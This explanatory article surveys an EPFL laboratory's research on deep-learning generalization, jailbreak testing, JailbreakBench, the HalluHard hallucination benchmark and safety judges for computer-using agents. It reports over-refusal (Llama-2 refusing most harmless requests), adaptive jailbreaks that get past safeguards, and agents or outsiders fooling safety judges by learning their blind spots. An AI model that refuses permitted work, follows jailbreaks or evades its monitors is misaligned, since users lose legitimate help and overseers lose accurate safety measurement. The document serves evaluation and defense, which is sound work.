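A version of the diagonal linear network shows that the right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. With uncorrelated inputs of equal scale, the average-case form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case form equals the largest absolute value. For example, the coefficients (0.4, 0.8) have a sum of 1.2 and a maximum of 0.8, while (0, 1) has a sum and maximum of 1. The second pair is therefore flatter on average, but the first is flatter in the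 worst case. Which pair generalizes better depends on whether the true rule uses one input or both.

The study is convincing evidence against the blanket claim that flatter minima generalize better. It is less informative about training methods that deliberately seek flat minima, which may work for some other reason.

Weight decay raises a similar puzzle, because engineers use it almost everywhere and the textbook explanation fits poorly. It shrinks all parameters slightly at every step:

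w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w),

where η is the step size and λ sets the strength. In the textbook account, small parameters keep the model simple and prevent overfitting. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested this by training ResNet-18s on between 10,000 and 5 million images with the same total amount of training, so that the number of passes through the data ranged from 500 to one. Weight decay lowered the test error at both ends. With 500 passes the networks still fitted their training data perfectly, so it had not stopped them from memorizing. With one pass there was no overfitting to prevent.

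In a second comparison, networks trained with different initial step sizes ended with the same training error and parameter norm but different test errors. The final parameter norm therefore cannot explain the benefit.

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that in image networks, weight decay keeps the noise of SGD from vanishing. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, enlarging its parameters can still reduce the training loss, and as the loss approaches zero, so does the noise. Weight decay blocks this parameter growth. With large steps, the noise then persists and creates an implicit bias toward solutions whose outputs respond less to parameter changes.

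This is a conjecture supported by experiments, and its derivation uses several approximations. As ηλ increased, the networks' sensitivity to parameter changes fell steadily, but the test error reached a minimum and then rose, so lower sensitivity, like greater flatness, does not always come with lower test error.

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay does not protect them against overfitting in this setting. It instead changes the effective step size, the size of an update relative to the parameters. This better balances fast progress and low noise, and lowers the final training error. Weight decay also keeps training stable in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. The comparisons rule out the textbook account, that weight decay helps by preventing overfitting, for the networks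 tested. But these were only a handful of types, too few to support the paper's conclusion that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer".

### Fine-tuning language models

In 2024 the laboratory applied the same approach to instruction fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained language model to follow instructions using example instructions and responses. Developers had put much work into selecting good examples. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) simply took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

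They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this selection and on three alternatives: all of Alpaca, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest, and LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected or written by hand. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on the longest responses beat the other three. Against the LIMA model, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, with the rest tied. Results were similar with most other models and data, though with the larger Llama-2-13B the unedited long responses did not beat LIMA.

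The comparison with LIMA is good evidence that training on long responses does more than produce the longer answers that LLM judges tend to prefer. The model fine-tuned on LIMA lost to the one fine-tuned on the selected Alpaca responses, although the two models wrote answers of similar length. LIMA's training responses are also more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones, so length alone does not make good training data.

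The objection is stronger for the other two alternatives, whose models wrote shorter answers. A second judge, PaLM-2, agreed with GPT-4 but could share its bias. Human raters preferred the long-response model to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had told them to disregard length, but people may not be able to do so completely. Long responses also tend to be more detailed and may cover different topics, and the experiment does not separate the effects of detail and topic from the effect of length. "Alignment" in the title means following instructions well, and the comparisons do not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

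A newer study, *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026), varies the form of the training data instead of its selection. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on 1,000 small mazes. The model must list moves that take a player to a treasure without the player falling into a lake. The same maze can appear as a picture or as a list of coordinates, and the training examples can include written reasoning in different formats. One format imitates A*, a search algorithm that always finds a path if there is one.

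The training mazes ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, and the larger test mazes from 7×7 to 10×10. In the last column, the treasure was also farther from the start than in any training maze.

| Maze given as | Written reasoning | Small mazes | Larger mazes | Larger and farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Picture | Description of each move | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
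| Coordinates | Description of each move | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Updated coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates | Description and coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The coordinate formats have nearly the same accuracy on small mazes, but on the hardest test it ranges from 7% to 83%. Most of this difference comes from writing down the player's new position after each move. Showing the model all the shortest solutions to the same 1,000 mazes raised the best accuracy from 83% to 91%. The gap between pictures and text is harder to interpret because the picture models used different training settings.

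Even with the A* format, the model does not carry out the algorithm reliably. On larger mazes, its accuracy was 11% when the shortest solution had five turns and 1% when it had eight. Accuracy was 17% when the shortest solution required moves in all four directions, and training on 1,000 more mazes of this kind raised it to 55%. A model that carried out the algorithm would not need such examples, so this one has probably learned patterns that work for the kinds of path in its training data.

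The ranking of the formats also depends on the model. Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the coordinate experiments with three newer Qwen3.5 models. Without fine-tuning, the one with 2 billion parameters solved 98% of the small mazes and 78% of the larger, farther ones. Fine-tuning with updated coordinates lowered its score on the larger mazes to 61%, and adding descriptions lowered it to 50%. Only A* search and training on several solutions per maze raised that score, to between 79% and 84%.

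## Tests of language models and agents

The laboratory trains the networks in its controlled experiments itself and can change one thing at a time. It cannot do this with models that companies release. Outsiders can often only send these models text and read the replies, so tests show what a model does but rarely why.

Such tests also cannot prove that a model is unable to give harmful answers, no matter how many requests it refuses, although a single harmful answer is enough to prove that it can.

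The group's work on images led to these tests. According to EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024), the research on language models builds on Andriushchenko's thesis. In both areas, the group checks whether a model that passes a standard test would also withstand an opponent who has studied the model.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

In 2024 Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found that the safeguards of leading models of that time failed under tests adapted to each model.

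A fixed test applies the same list of attacks to every model. Models have different weaknesses, so a model gets a good score if the list misses its weak point. A developer can also block the attacks on a published list, which improves the score but may do little against other attacks. Andriushchenko told EPFL that applying existing attacks directly leads to "a significant overestimation of robustness". He recommends using both fixed tests and tests adapted to each model, because no single approach worked well enough on every model.

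Weak attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared four attack methods on Meta's Llama-2. Three succeeded on between 0% and 3% of harmful requests, while the EPFL group's method succeeded on 90%. An evaluator using only the other three would have concluded that the model was almost immune. The success rate of known attacks is therefore only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, just as an image network's accuracy under a known attack is only an upper bound on its robustness.

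Results for models that a company hosts can also go out of date. After Chao and colleagues released their collection of attacks, the success rate of one method on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them. The drop is good evidence that the models now resist those attacks, but weak evidence that they would resist new ones.

Flammarion told EPFL that the 2024 findings "highlight a critical gap in current approaches to LLM safety", and that he hoped adapted tests would become a source of information about the robustness of leading models. EPFL also reported that the work had informed the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5. Andriushchenko said only that the company had used the findings to evaluate its models. Chao and colleagues count the Gemini 1.5 team among the early users of their benchmark. It is not clear from these accounts whether Google changed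 the model in response.

### A common test for refusals

Adapted tests are hard to compare because two teams may use different requests, put in different amounts of effort and disagree about what counts as a success. JailbreakBench therefore standardizes the requests, the model settings and the scoring, but lets researchers submit any attack or defense.

The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The categories follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the requests and took the other 45 from earlier collections. Each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, the partner of a request for a fake charity's business model is a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

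The harmless requests are there because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, whereas Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Some of Llama-2's apparent safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. Chao and colleagues treat this test as a quick check rather than a full measure of usefulness, partly because some of the harmless requests are borderline.

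An attack's score is the percentage of the 100 harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. With so few requests, small differences between scores mean little. If the requests were a random sample and the true success rate were 50%, the standard error would be 5 percentage points.

The score also depends on the judge, which decides whether an answer is harmful. The benchmark's rules count an answer as safe if it begins by agreeing to help but contains nothing useful. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 responses to attacks. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct label. Chao and colleagues then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and compared six automatic judges on all 300. In the table, false alarms are the percentage of harmless responses that the judge labeled harmful, and misses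 are the percentage of harmful responses that it labeled harmless.

| Judge | Agreement with labels | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Agreement with the labels is not enough to show that a judge is good. The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 responses were harmful, so a judge that called every response harmless would have agreed with the labels 63% of the time, more often than the phrase-matching rules did. Llama Guard agreed with them 72% of the time but missed most of the harmful responses.

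The two most accurate judges were Llama-3-70B, with 28 errors, and GPT-4, with 29. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can run the same version of it, whereas GPT-4 is expensive to use and OpenAI can change it. They do not allow researchers to use this judge when developing a submission, because an attack developed with it could succeed by exploiting its mistakes.

The benchmark is only partly the laboratory's work. Six of its twelve authors were at the University of Pennsylvania, three at EPFL, two at ETH Zurich and one at Sony AI. Of the four joint first authors, two were at Pennsylvania, one at ETH Zurich and one, Andriushchenko, at EPFL.

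EPFL's most visible contributions are the strongest of the four attack methods and the website code, which comes from RobustBench. Pennsylvania contributed another attack method and one of the defenses. Both, along with JailbreakBench itself, are also chapters in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich had co-written a 2020 paper on adapting attacks to each defense, which Chao and colleagues cite as the proper way to test a defense.

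*JailbreakBench* appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track. Its original comparison covered Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The requests were last updated in September 2024, according to the benchmark's Hugging Face page. Developers have had plenty of time to train on these requests, so a good score for a model from late 2026 would be hard to interpret.

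### Invented facts in long conversations

A model can also give invented facts to users who have no bad intentions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in three-turn conversations. Fan, Delsad and Flammarion were at EPFL, and Andriushchenko had already moved to Tübingen. EPFL's Center for Digital Trust lists the benchmark in its catalog (C4DT, *HalluHard*) under Martin Jaggi's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, so this too is a shared project.

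HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

An LLM judge then extracts individual claims, searches the web and reads the sources, including PDFs. It checks whether the cited source exists and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model generated the claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it describes questions whose answers must not change over time.

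Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. An answer with even one of these counts as a hallucination.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three citation-based subjects and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per subject. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models, rounded to whole percentages.

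| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
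| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |

A true statement counts as a hallucination if its source does not support it, so the rates of 30% and 60% are higher than the share of the models' statements that were false. This standard is sensible for a lawyer or doctor who relies on the citations.

Web search helped most with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still had unsupported content. Some content remained unsupported partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers without being able to check the details.

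In the citation-based subjects, hallucinations became more frequent as the conversation went on. Each model's input includes its earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, hallucinations became less frequent, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

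Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they decline to answer rather than guess. Models declined more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains traces of the obscure items, so a guess has some chance of being right.

These results predate the models of late 2026. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model hallucinates significantly less, but gives no HalluHard results. The table may therefore overstate how often the newest models fail, though by how much is unknown.

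### How reliable are the judges?

To check HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours reviewing more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. Web search lowered the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions by 54 percentage points, far more than the judge's errors could explain, but those errors could easily produce a gap of two or three points between models.

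In 2025 the group extended its work on benchmarks with OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Agents are harder to grade than written answers because they act, and a judge may have to read a long record of actions and decide whether any of them was unsafe. As an example, Andriushchenko told EPFL that an agent deleting one file on request may be fine, but deleting the whole file system would be a catastrophe for the user.

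Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, of which 10 are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones will flag 9 unsafe runs and 9 safe ones. The total of 18 is nearly twice the true number of unsafe runs. GPT-4 came close to these error rates on the JailbreakBench examples, where it caught 90.9% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the harmless ones.

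In general, if p is the true share of unsafe runs, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the judge reports a share of

r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

The same judge can be adequate for a dangerous agent and nearly useless for a safe one, as the results for 1,000 runs show:

| Truly unsafe runs | Runs the judge flags | Flagged runs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 450 |
| 100 | 180 | 90 |
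| 50 | 140 | 45 |
| 10 | 108 | 9 |

If a developer cut unsafe runs by 90%, from 100 to 10, the benchmark would show a drop of only 40%, from 180 to 108. Judges that work well for measuring successful attacks, where harmful answers are common, may therefore fail for agents that rarely misbehave.

Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the total with p = (r − f)/(1 − m − f). In the first example, this gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10%, the true rate. But the correction does not identify which runs were unsafe, and it requires error rates measured on similar runs. Error rates measured on short chat answers may not hold for long records of actions.

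A judge can also get the total number of unsafe runs nearly right while misclassifying many individual runs. With Llama Guard's error rates from JailbreakBench, 100 runs of which 10 were unsafe would produce about 12 flags, but only about 4 of those flags would be correct.

Flammarion's project for Schmidt Sciences addresses this problem. It aims to develop safety judges for LLM agents and test their accuracy and robustness under strict protocols. The funder listed the project under its AI Safety Science program, which it later renamed Science of Trustworthy AI.

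Accuracy here includes the two error rates. Robustness matters because an LLM judge reads text written by the agent it is grading, and perhaps text from websites the agent visited. Some of that text could mislead the judge, accidentally or deliberately. A judge with low error rates on a fixed set of labeled runs may still fail against an agent or an outsider who has learned what the judge misses.
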